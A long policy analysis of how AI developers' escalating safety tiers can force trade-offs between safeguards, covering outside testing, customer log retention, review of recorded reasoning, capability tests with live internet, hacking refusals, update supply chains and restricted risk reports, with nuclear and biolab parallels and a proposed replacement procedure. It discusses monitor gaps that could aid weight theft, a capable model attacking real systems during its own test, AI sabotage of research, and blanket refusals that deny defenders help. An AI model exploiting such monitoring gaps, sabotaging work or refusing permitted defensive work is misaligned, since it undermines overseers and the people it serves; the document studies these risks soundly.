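Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

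Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who have family, romantic or household ties to its staff. It doesn't exclude friends of staff or people who share a workplace with them. Like outside testers, reviewers depend on the developer for access. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its choices.

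METR's record is better than this criticism might suggest, because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice on automated research, the subject on which Anthropic has the most to lose. METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem, since it can publish an objection but can't make Anthropic stop training a model or reveal a redacted passage.

In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations. Having several reviewers would make it harder for the company to rely on one it finds agreeable, as long as some of them review the same material. But the policy lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers, so a section might have only one reviewer.

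### Disclosure laws

Anthropic's rules on risk reports are voluntary, and it handles its legal duties in separate documents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Developers also send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the law doesn't require any outsider to read the full documents.

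New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove details from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

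Readers can learn more about what is missing under California's approach, but the EU's better ensures that someone outside the company can read the missing material. None of the three requires an outsider to publish an opinion on whether the redactions were fair, though Anthropic's policy does require this for a full review.

### Unexpected readers and whistleblowers

A good reviewer can check an argument at least as well as most employees could, but can't supply facts that someone elsewhere in the company happens to know. In the contractor case, an engineer who maintained the rating platform might have known that the filters were off there, while a reviewer would probably have had no reason to ask.

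Suppose that a hidden passage contains a mistake, that each reader has the same small chance of noticing and reporting it, and that one reader in 10,000 (an invented figure) would leak the passage.

| | 200 readers | 3,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a mistake that 1 reader in 100 would notice | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Someone reports a mistake that 1 reader in 1,000 would notice | 18% | 95% |
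| Someone leaks the passage | 2% | 26% |

Restricting a report to two hundred readers greatly reduces the chance of a leak. Those readers catch most of the fairly obvious mistakes but miss most of the obscure ones. Anthropic could improve the odds of catching obscure mistakes by choosing readers with very different jobs, including people who run the systems the report describes.

A wide readership doesn't guarantee that lapses are caught quickly either. Anthropic's account of its biological weapons filters was public from May 2025, so anyone who worked on the rating platform could have compared the platform with that account, but the lapse still lasted about 11 months.

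Restricting the full report can also make whistleblowing harder. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer in charge of it. It promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Since February, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But these protections help only people who know enough to be worried. A company can also more easily guess who complained about a passage when only 200 people have read it, which may discourage honest critics as well as spies.

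SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Many of these employees would probably be among the 200, but the platform engineer might be in neither group.

Outside reviewers restrict information too. METR (2026) has six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This is sensible because a reviewer with several developers' secrets is an attractive target, but it also prevents colleagues who might notice a mistake in the review from seeing what it is based on.

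Some facts, though, help an attacker no matter who else learns them. If a monitor misses a certain kind of file transfer, telling 3,000 employees shows any spy among them how to steal the weights, and most of the others can't fix the gap. Better staff screening lowers that risk but doesn't remove it when the adversary is a foreign intelligence service. Sharing a training method that would save a rival months of work carries a similar risk. When a report contains facts like these, sharing all of it with everyone probably does conflict with strict security, and it is reasonable to share it instead with a small, varied group of employees and outside reviewers.

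The argument for restricting access is much weaker for conclusions, estimates and doubts, which rarely help an attacker. It also weakens with time, because once Anthropic has repaired the monitor, it can tell the rest of its staff, and often the public, what was wrong. Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 sets a date for restoring redacted passages, but SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist when it is safe to publish.

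## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, the developer takes something away. When Anthropic limits a full risk report to a few hundred readers, for example, other employees lose access to it. By contrast, a developer can protect a data centre better just by adding guards. But removing a measure doesn't prove that there was a conflict. There is a conflict only if the measure would do net harm at the stricter tier, improving it would not fix the harm, and its function is still needed at that tier.

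| Lower-tier measure | Function | What makes it harmful | What takes its place | What is lost | Is the conflict real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing by outsiders | Finding flaws | The connection is a route to the weights | Testing on site, by governments or with submitted code | Speed, some independence | Yes, for models with only internal users |
| Deleting customers' conversations at once | Confidentiality | It hides attacks spread over many requests | Storage under the customer's control | The option of having no record | Yes, if such attacks are a serious threat |
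| Sending all recorded reasoning out for review | Detecting misbehaviour | The channel is large enough to steal the weights | Review inside the enclave, with samples sent out | Full access for outside reviewers | Yes at SL5, perhaps not at SL4 |
| Capability tests without product safeguards, some with live internet | Measuring what a model can do | The model can attack real systems | Better isolation and monitoring, a stored copy of the web | Realism in long attacks | Only for live internet access; the rest needs more of the same |
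| Refusing risky hacking requests from everyone | Preventing misuse | Defenders lose a tool they need | Verified access | Certainty that no attacker gets help | Yes, for known defenders |
| Installing updates straight from suppliers | Closing known flaws | Corrupted code gets in | Screening, review and signing | Days of extra exposure | Yes, by a narrow margin |
| Sharing full safety evidence with all staff | Finding mistakes | Spies learn where the gaps are | Selected staff and outside reviewers | Facts that only an unexpected reader knows | Only for details that help attackers |

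All seven measures do a job that the stricter tier still needs. They differ mainly in whether a better version would remove the harm. Improving remote testing wouldn't, because the connection itself is the problem. Improving capability tests mostly would, since a developer can leave the classifiers off, build a better sandbox, and only has to remove the live internet access.

Net harm is the hardest condition to establish. In the invented update example, a small change in the chance of a break-in would have reversed the result for the isolated network. The remote-testing and recorded-reasoning cases depend less on such estimates because they follow from how the SL5 network works. But that network is a draft design, and developers have built only prototypes of isolated environments. The conversation-log case is the best documented, because Anthropic publicly withdrew a protection from paying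 customers and introduced a substitute within months.

### Four outcomes

A developer can replace a measure, move it, narrow it to fewer people or strengthen it.

Deletion is the clearest example of a safeguard being replaced. Customers who wanted confidentiality used to get it because nobody kept the text, and now they get it by holding the text and the keys themselves. A staging area and a review also replace direct installation of updates, but the developer still wants to install fixes quickly and can speed up the review to do so.

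Outside testing and the review of reasoning both move closer to where the model weights are kept. Much of the work stays the same, but whoever runs the building where it takes place now has control over it.

Narrowing refusals frees verified defenders from a restriction that still applies to strangers, whereas narrowing safety evidence means fewer people benefit from it. In both cases, the people who lose out tend to be those who don't fit a category, such as a skilled independent researcher or an engineer whose platform turns out to matter.

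Capability tests are the most mixed case, since isolation and monitoring get stronger while a stored copy of the web replaces the live one. Counting these changes as one measure would be misleading, whether it was labelled a conflict or an ordinary improvement.

Outside testing is mixed too, since a developer that sells its model only has to make remote testing more secure.

### Causes of conflict

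Several of the measures spread access or information. This works well while the information has little value, because each additional person may notice a problem and can't leak much of value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a company framework that allows open-source release at Level 1 and calls for maximum security at Level 4, where open release is presumably no longer acceptable.

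The number of people who should share a secret falls gradually as the secret becomes more valuable. Suppose that *n* people have read a document, that each reader has a chance *p* of reporting a mistake in it and a chance *q* of leaking it, and that the mistake and the leak would do harm *H* and *V*. One more reader is worth having as long as:

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ × *H* > *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ × *V*

The left side shrinks quickly as *n* grows, because each new reader is more likely to report something already found. The right side hardly changes. If each reader has a 1% chance of making a report and a 0.01% chance of causing a leak (both figures are invented), the best number of readers is about 460 when the two harms are equal. It falls to about 230 if a leak is ten times as bad and to about 70 if it is 50 times as bad. At 100 times, even the first reader isn't worth the risk. Narrowing is therefore often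 a better response than secrecy, and the right number of readers depends on the passage.

Other measures store data that could be stolen, such as customers' conversations or the central record of a company's research. These records become more attractive targets as models improve, but reviewers also need them more at stricter tiers, to catch a slow attack or to search for old incidents. Getting rid of them would therefore hinder review, so the practical question is usually who holds them and who can read all of them.

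A measure can also protect against one threat while making another worse. Fast updates keep out attackers who exploit published flaws but let in attackers who have taken over a supplier. Deletion protects customers from a thief who breaks into the provider, but it also protects a thief who is using a customer's account. Because these measures still work against the threats they were designed for, a developer that checks only for that may not notice the harm.

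Capability tests add another cause, because the old arrangement relied on the model being weak. The same internet connection can become dangerous when the model becomes more capable.

### Why the adversary predicts conflict better than the tier number

A tier number shows roughly how much protection a model needs. It gives little information about who might exploit the protection already there.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 security both for models that could help with biological weapons and for models that could do a junior researcher's work. A public bug bounty would help a lot against biological misuse, where the main worry was jailbreaks, but much less with a model that could do research, where the concerns were theft and the model's own goals.

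The same is true of two equally capable models when one is sold to customers and the other is kept inside the company. Remote testing conflicts with security only for the internal model. Anthropic's main framework also has no capability threshold for hacking, so nobody could have predicted the trouble with refusals from its tiers.

A stronger version of a familiar adversary usually calls for more of the same. If burglars bring better tools, a data centre needs better locks. Conflicts tend to appear when a tier adds an adversary who can make use of an existing measure:

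- A foreign intelligence service can use a tester's remote connection, which an amateur could probably do little with.
- A spy on the staff can use a report about gaps in monitoring.
- A capable model can use the internet connection in its own test.

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should withstand, so a level's number largely identifies the adversary. A developer still has to examine what each attacker could exploit, because the benchmarks for each level include every control from the levels below it.

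Uniform refusal fits this explanation least well, because no attacker exploits a refusal directly. It becomes harmful when defenders come to need the model, partly to deal with attackers who are using other models. For this case, it is more useful to ask who loses the model's help than who could exploit the refusal.

The explanation also came after the cases, so it was easy to fit to them. Nuclear plants and biological laboratories faced similar conflicts long before AI developers did, so they offer a partly independent check on it.

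### A classification from safety engineering

In industrial engineering, safety usually means preventing accidents and security means preventing deliberate harm. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses four types of interaction between the two, taken from earlier research. This report adds the AI examples below.

| Type | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
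| Reinforcing | A measure for one also helps the other | An offline test environment keeps agents in and outside attackers out |
| Conditional | One depends on the other | Refusals prevent misuse only while nobody steals the weights |
| Antagonistic | Together, the two lead to a conflict | Remote testing and a network with no outside connection |
| Independent | Neither affects the other | The wording of a refusal and the lock on a data centre |

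The way two safeguards interact can change from one tier to another. Outside testing and secrecy are nearly independent when testers only send prompts to a product already on sale, but antagonistic on an isolated network. In the paper's case study, the same events led to very different assessments depending on how they interacted.

The classification doesn't fit every AI case neatly. Fast updates and supplier review are both security measures, and the dispute over conversation logs is between protecting customers' confidentiality and detecting misuse. The types are still useful for these cases if we treat them as relations between any two protective aims.

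A systematic review, *From antagonisms to synergies*, found that research on safety and security concentrates on harmful interactions and has hardly analysed helpful ones. The seven AI cases have the same bias because each began with a suspected conflict, so they can't show how common conflicts are. In the NIST family of controls where one software list replaced another, the other ten controls kept everything from the lower tiers, which suggests that adding safeguards to existing ones is normally fine.

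### Nuclear power plants

*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by an expert group at the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, starts with measures that serve both safety and security. A reactor's containment structure keeps radioactive material in after an accident and also protects the reactor from an assault. Access controls keep out both intruders and unqualified workers, and their records help confirm that everyone has left during an evacuation.

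Barriers that delay attackers can also delay firefighters or block an escape route. Heavy bunkers make routine maintenance harder. If guards have to shoot toward critical safety equipment, they could damage it while defending the plant.

Safety and security also conflict over sharing information. Plants share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, while security staff share information only with those who need to know. Some documents are subject to both practices. For example, a probabilistic safety analysis identifies which combinations of failures would do serious damage, so a terrorist could use it as a guide. The IAEA group recommends protecting such details while staying open about most safety information, which is similar to the distinction between conclusions and exploitable details in an AI risk report.

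The nuclear examples support the point about adversaries. The report came after terrorist attacks had prompted new security measures, and the conflicts it describes come from adding defences against terrorists to plants designed mainly around accidents. It also says that high radiation may not deter attackers who are willing to die, and that the main threat to power plants is sabotage, whereas stores of weapons-usable material may need to guard mainly against theft.

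Nuclear regulators set a design basis threat, which specifies the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that American nuclear weapons facilities have to prepare for a larger threat than commercial power plants do. Guards who would reliably stop three well-trained attackers might be hopeless against ten.

The IAEA group expects safety and security specialists who work together to find specific solutions to many conflicts. When they can't, it wants them to choose the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. A later IAEA article, *New Publication*, quotes an official who sets a stricter aim, that neither kind of measure should compromise the other. That is a sensible goal for a designer, but it gives no guidance when some compromise is unavoidable. The older rule does, although it requires comparing risks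 that may be very hard to estimate.

### Biological laboratories

The levels in a laboratory manual from the CDC, the US public health agency, are explicitly cumulative. For work with infected animals, level 2 consists of level 1 practice "plus" further measures, level 3 builds on level 2, and level 4 builds on level 3. Level 2 adds biohazard warning signs, so levels 3 and 4 also include them.

The manual's standard practice is to name the biological agent on the sign on the door. The sign warns cleaners and rescuers who might otherwise walk into danger, but it also shows a thief which room to break into. A measure introduced at level 2 to protect careless or uninformed people is therefore most useful to a thief at level 4, where some agents are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment.

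The World Health Organization reduced the information it recommended for laboratory signs in the 2004 edition of its laboratory manual, according to WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006). It recommended listing only the laboratory's safety level, the responsible scientist's name and telephone number, and an emergency contact. Rescuers can still learn what is inside, but they have to call someone first, which could delay them in a fire.

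The 2009 edition of the CDC manual acknowledged the same conflict but left each institution to strike a balance. Where no law requires a biosecurity programme, it put the health of staff and the surrounding community ahead of security. In an emergency, it put human life first. These priorities make sense when a locked door poses an immediate danger and theft is only a possibility. They are harder to apply to AI models, because stealing one could itself endanger many lives.

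On locked exits, WHO wants staff to be able to leave quickly without giving everyone free access to dangerous material. It also wants rescuers to be able to get in while the laboratory keeps track of that material. A door that opens freely from the inside and a separately locked freezer would probably meet most of this need. By the three-part test, the exit is mainly a design problem, while the name on the sign is a real conflict.

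### Guards as possible insiders

After the attacks of September 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in the *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, partly because any guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan recounts in *How a System Backfires* that Sagan compared the problem to adding engines to an aircraft. A spare engine helps if another stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane.

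If each guard independently has a chance *p* of being an insider, the chance of at least one among *n* guards is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an illustrative *p* of 1%, the result is about 10% for 10 guards and 39% for 50.

| Guards | At least one insider | At least two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |

The last column matters because of Bunn's reply. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, which bars anyone from performing a critical task alone. One insider among 50 guards could then do little without a second insider, and the chance of a second among the 50 is slightly lower than the chance of a single insider among ten guards without the rule. The two insiders would also have to be on duty together. More guards with this rule can therefore be safer than fewer guards, so Sagan's example doesn't necessarily show a real conflict, since adding another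 safeguard may solve the problem.

Hurried hiring weakens that reply. Bunn cites evidence that some American plants checked and trained new guards less thoroughly after 2001. If this doubled the chance that each guard is an insider to 2%, a force of 50 would have a 64% chance of containing at least one insider and a 26% chance of containing at least two. Ghaffarzadegan found a similar effect in a simulation. When the number of guards grew but the capacity to supervise them did not, security rose at first and then fell before it reached the desired level.

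Sagan also expected guards to slacken when they could leave the work to others. In one version of the calculation, each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each new guard instead makes the others 5% less effective than before, the force soon becomes almost certain to succeed. Nobody had the data to choose between these assumptions. Bunn suggested collecting it from mock attacks, which nuclear sites already stage.

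*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Bunn and Sagan later wrote together and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This confirms that guards are a real part of the problem. It doesn't show how likely any one guard was to steal, which also depends on how many guards those sites employed.

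AI developers face the same tradeoff when a stricter tier calls for more escorts, log investigators, or engineers to write software in-house, because each person added for security could also be an insider threat. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action reduces this added risk, as long as the company doesn't lower its hiring standards to find them. A hardware limit on outgoing data needs far fewer people, so it adds protection with little added insider risk.

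## How a framework can replace a safeguard without weakening protection

A rule that a developer may never drop a safeguard is easy to check and hard to abuse. Anyone can spot a missing safeguard by comparing this year's list with last year's, without having to understand the safeguard, see confidential evidence or trust the developer's judgement.

If the rule allows replacement, somebody has to judge whether the new measure is as good as the old one. The developer usually knows the most about that, but it isn't impartial, because safeguards cost it money, delay its work and drive away customers, while much of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on other people. Even employees who sincerely think a measure has become harmful may be influenced by how much easier their work would be without it.

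In an invented example, a developer proposes to drop ten safeguards. Two of them do more harm than good at the new tier, and dropping each one would avoid 10 units of harm. The other eight are only inconvenient, and dropping each one would cause 5 units.

| Rule | Harmful safeguards dropped | Useful safeguards dropped | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drop anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer decides and drops all ten | 2 | 8 | −20 |
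| A reviewer approves 90% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones | 1.8 | 1.6 | +10 |

Here a ban is much better than leaving the choice to the developer, even though it keeps two harmful safeguards in place. Review is better still, but only if the reviewer approves fewer than 45% of the bad proposals. A developer without such a reviewer is probably right to use cumulative tiers.

### Commitments that developers have weakened

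A ban on dropping safeguards doesn't stop a developer from rewriting the framework. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's tiers were largely cumulative, but the company still weakened two commitments shortly before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that the current version did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations" and that these were still missing.

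The charge that Anthropic gave up the commitment quietly is only partly fair. Its March 2025 changelog records the decision, so a careful reader could have found it. Anthropic reasoned that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. But Anthropic withdrew the original commitment about two months before it would have had to keep it.

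The other change, on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route to mass misuse than theft, and that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal a model. For models that could do a junior researcher's work, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

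These arguments about which adversaries a tier has to stop are reasonable, but they are harder to accept because Anthropic had to meet the standard later that month. An outsider can't tell whether the company narrowed the standard because the threat was small or because it could not have met the original version in time.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It also moved security at roughly RAND's SL4 level from its own future commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any protection already in place.

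Anthropic's main stated reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Another reason, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

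In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and might change its mind about that too. The policy is somewhat stronger than that, because Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft. He saw the change as a sign that Anthropic thought its safety plans needed to go into "triage mode". He thought methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

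GovAI's reviewers disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but later changed their minds. They noted that the old policy had always contained an escape clause, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They also noted that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why.

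On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So a company that gives up a pledge to pause may still pause. But under the old pledge, outsiders knew in advance when to expect a pause, while this one depended on a decision by the company's leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks unsafe. If a company can rewrite its framework, the framework can't fully require it to hold back a model.

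Anthropic explained most of its changes. Stelling and colleagues found unexplained changes only at xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with an acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder for outsiders to measure.

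Few of these changes came with a new measure that would do the job of the one removed. Anthropic's risk reports make a high risk easier to see, but they don't stop a release as the pause pledge was supposed to. A good way to tell whether a change replaces a safeguard or weakens protection is therefore to check whether another measure now does the same job.

### Lists, arguments and overlays

How easily outsiders can ask that question depends on how the developer writes the framework. A fixed list of measures, such as RAND's benchmarks, is the easiest kind of framework to check, but a developer that finds a listed measure harmful has to keep it or break the rule.

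Anthropic moved away from lists of controls in stages. In October 2024 it replaced many of the detailed ASL-3 requirements with overall standards, so it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. Since February 2026 it has set out future tiers as arguments that a developer should be able to make, because it found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. For each argument, it names the people or systems that the safeguards must stop. For models that can automate research, it recommends to the industry an argument that covers malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic had excluded these insiders from ASL-3.

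A safety argument deals easily with conflicts because the developer can leave out a harmful measure, but the developer can just as easily leave out a useful one. Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation may differ greatly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers developed safety cases, structured arguments of this kind, for mature technical systems. They are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they may give a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown risks.

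An overlay starts from an existing baseline and records each change to it. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format for the SL5 draft partly because it shows readers what differs from the baseline without repeating the rest. The draft leaves NIST's base requirements in place, except for one choice, which it marks "Not applicable".

The draft is more flexible about buildings. It adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified information and openly replaces parts of them. The company's own highest clearance takes the place of a government clearance, and the company's security chief or site security manager approves the room. Readers can therefore see the old measure, the new one and the main doubt, which is whether private vetting is good enough.

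Thiergart and colleagues also state the assumption about size that their cap on outgoing data depends on. If that assumption fails, "alternative controls are required", though the draft doesn't name any.

| | Fixed list | Safety argument | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it names | Measures | The threat and why it will fail | A baseline and each change to it |
| How to spot a dropped measure | Compare two lists | Compare two long arguments, which may have redactions | Read the recorded changes |
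| What happens in a conflict | The harmful measure stays | The developer leaves it out | The developer can record a replacement, if the rules allow one |
| Main weakness | Too rigid | Depends on the developer's judgement | Needs a good baseline |

An overlay that allows only additions has the same problem as a list, as the SL5 draft's rule on automatic updates shows. Overlays also work better for computer security than for refusals or model testing, which have nothing comparable to NIST's catalogue as a common starting point.

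A developer could combine the formats by keeping a list as its baseline, recording every departure from it as in an overlay, and attaching a short safety argument to each departure. Outsiders could then find the changes quickly and concentrate on the reasons for them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI's framework is mostly about outcomes. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI staff describe the planned safeguards in a report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but a board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI therefore has people who could approve a replacement safeguard, though none of them is outside the company.

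Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, combines capability and security levels with a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this judgement as part of a holistic assessment and says it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical threshold. A Frontier Risk newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a stricter security level in the April update but found the new governance section thin. It also criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

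The EU's Code of Practice is also mainly about outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers must set thresholds for acceptable risk, with a safety margin that allows for people bypassing or disabling a safeguard. Developers must also reassess the risk after adding safeguards and give their reasons for releasing a model. The Code also lists security measures, but a signatory may use a different one if it achieves the same objective, which is the closest of the three to a rule for replacement.

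None of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appears to have a rule for safeguards that work against each other. All twelve cover how the company will update the policy, but that doesn't settle what to do when two requirements clash. Ziosi and colleagues point to a likely reason. Developers tend to decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and they often leave out how to combine those decisions. If one team is responsible for customers' confidentiality and another for detecting misuse, both can meet their targets without anyone checking how each team's measures affect the other's work.

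### Compensating controls

Ordinary computer security has an established way to make exceptions. The security standard for companies that handle payment cards lets a company replace a requirement with a compensating control if it has a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting the requirement. The control must serve the original requirement's purpose just as rigorously, give a similar level of defence, and offset the added risk. The company documents the constraint, the remaining risk, and how it tested the control and will maintain it. An assessor then reviews the exception, normally every year.

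A compensating control must also go beyond what the standard already requires. Otherwise a company could drop one of two compulsory measures and present the other as its substitute. Under NIST's similar guidance for its control catalogue, an organisation has to explain why it can't use the original control, show how the substitute provides comparable protection, and formally accept the remaining risk.

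The compensating-control approach needs some changes before it fits the AI cases. It was designed for companies that can't apply a measure, whereas these developers often could apply it but would cause harm by doing so. An assessor can usually confirm that an old machine won't run a certain program, but would find it much harder to confirm that customer logs prevent more harm than they cause. A change to a risk tier may also affect every model at that tier, while a compensating control normally covers one company's system.

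Some risk managers use a looser principle, "globally at least equivalent", which Ziosi and colleagues describe. It allows an organisation to accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Deciding whether a safeguard does net harm requires this kind of comparison, but the principle is too loose for judging a substitute, because a developer could then make up for weaker detection of misuse by hiring more guards. It is better to compare the substitute with the old measure on the same function, and then weigh any remaining loss against other risks.

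### A procedure for replacing a safeguard

A developer could combine these parts as follows:

1. For each safeguard, write down its function, the adversaries it should stop and the assumptions it depends on.
2. Whenever a model moves to a new tier, decide whether to keep, strengthen, narrow, move or replace each safeguard. Keeping it is the default and needs no justification.
3. Before narrowing, moving or replacing a safeguard, show that it does net harm at the new tier and that improving it would not solve the problem.
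4. Get the substitute working before the old measure stops.
5. Publish the change, the reason for it, the protection that it gives up and a date for reviewing it.
6. Have someone independent approve the change before it takes effect.

The default in step 2 keeps most of the advantage of cumulative tiers. Outsiders can still compare the lists of safeguards, and the developer has to explain anything that is missing. Narrowing a safeguard also needs a justification, because it takes protection or access away from someone even if the safeguard keeps its name.

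Recording assumptions lets a developer notice problems before a model reaches a new tier. If the developer has recorded the assumption that the model in a hacking test is too weak to attack real systems, a sudden improvement in the model's score is a reason to look at the test again. With such a record, AISI might have reconsidered open internet access sooner.

Step 4 is a problem when the old measure is doing serious harm. The developer can then stop the activity that needs the measure until a substitute is ready. Anthropic did roughly this in October, when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It temporarily lost some information about its models but avoided continuing with a known danger.

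Anthropic already promises part of step 5. It must report noteworthy changes to safeguards described in its risk reports, generally in the next report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, and explicitly distinguishes these from temporary changes. That distinction is convenient during a short outage, but attackers can exploit a gap of a few weeks, so a temporary replacement needs an end date, and it needs approval as much as a permanent one does.

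The public notice can omit details that would help an attacker, as long as the approver sees them. It should still describe the change's drawbacks. For example, "We have improved our privacy protections" would be a poor description of a change that also makes misuse harder to detect.

For step 6, Anthropic could require both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve replacements. Both must already approve a risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's yearly outside review would not be enough, because it checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. The approver also needs the power to refuse, because an objection published after the change has taken effect gives the developer much less reason to reconsider.

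### Customer logs as a worked example

Anthropic's treatment of customer logs in 2026 shows what the procedure would have changed. Deleting logs immediately protects confidentiality, while storing them helps detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic first gave up immediate deletion so that it could detect these attacks, then gave up that detection for some customers to protect their confidentiality.

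| | 9 June: 30-day storage | 1 September: interim zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| Function that lost protection | Confidentiality | Detecting attacks spread over many requests |
| Was a substitute ready? | Partly, through limits on who could read the text | No, the public beta came 12 weeks later |
| What could customers or Anthropic do meanwhile? | Customers could stay on older models | Anthropic limited the offer to certain customers and uses |
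| Independent approval | None announced | None announced |

The June change comes fairly close to passing. The conflict was plausible, and better deletion would not have solved it. Anthropic had no full substitute for confidentiality, but customers who couldn't accept storage could keep zero retention on older models, in effect putting off the new model until a substitute existed. An approver might still have asked for better evidence that split attacks were common and a reason for choosing 30 days.

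The interim offer in September fails step 4 because Anthropic stopped storing some customers' conversations before the new monitoring was ready. Anthropic relied partly on its real-time classifiers, but these would not count as compensation under the payment card standard because they were already running under the 30-day rule. The limits on customers and uses would count, though they did little about stolen logins.

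Under the procedure, Anthropic could have kept the 30-day rule until the beta, or asked an independent approver for an exception with a fixed end date. The approver could have required customers to use phishing-resistant logins and to keep their own encrypted copies of their conversations, even though no automated monitor was reading them yet. Once the new system was running, it could have searched those copies for earlier attacks. Some firms would have needed weeks to set up the storage, but they could have stayed on older models until then.

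Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about the permanent design, which was a good way to find out whether it met their need for confidentiality but a poor substitute for independent approval. A customer such as a bank has little reason to care whether Anthropic can detect misuse by other customers. The independent approver would need to understand both privacy and cyberattacks, or two approvers would need to work together.

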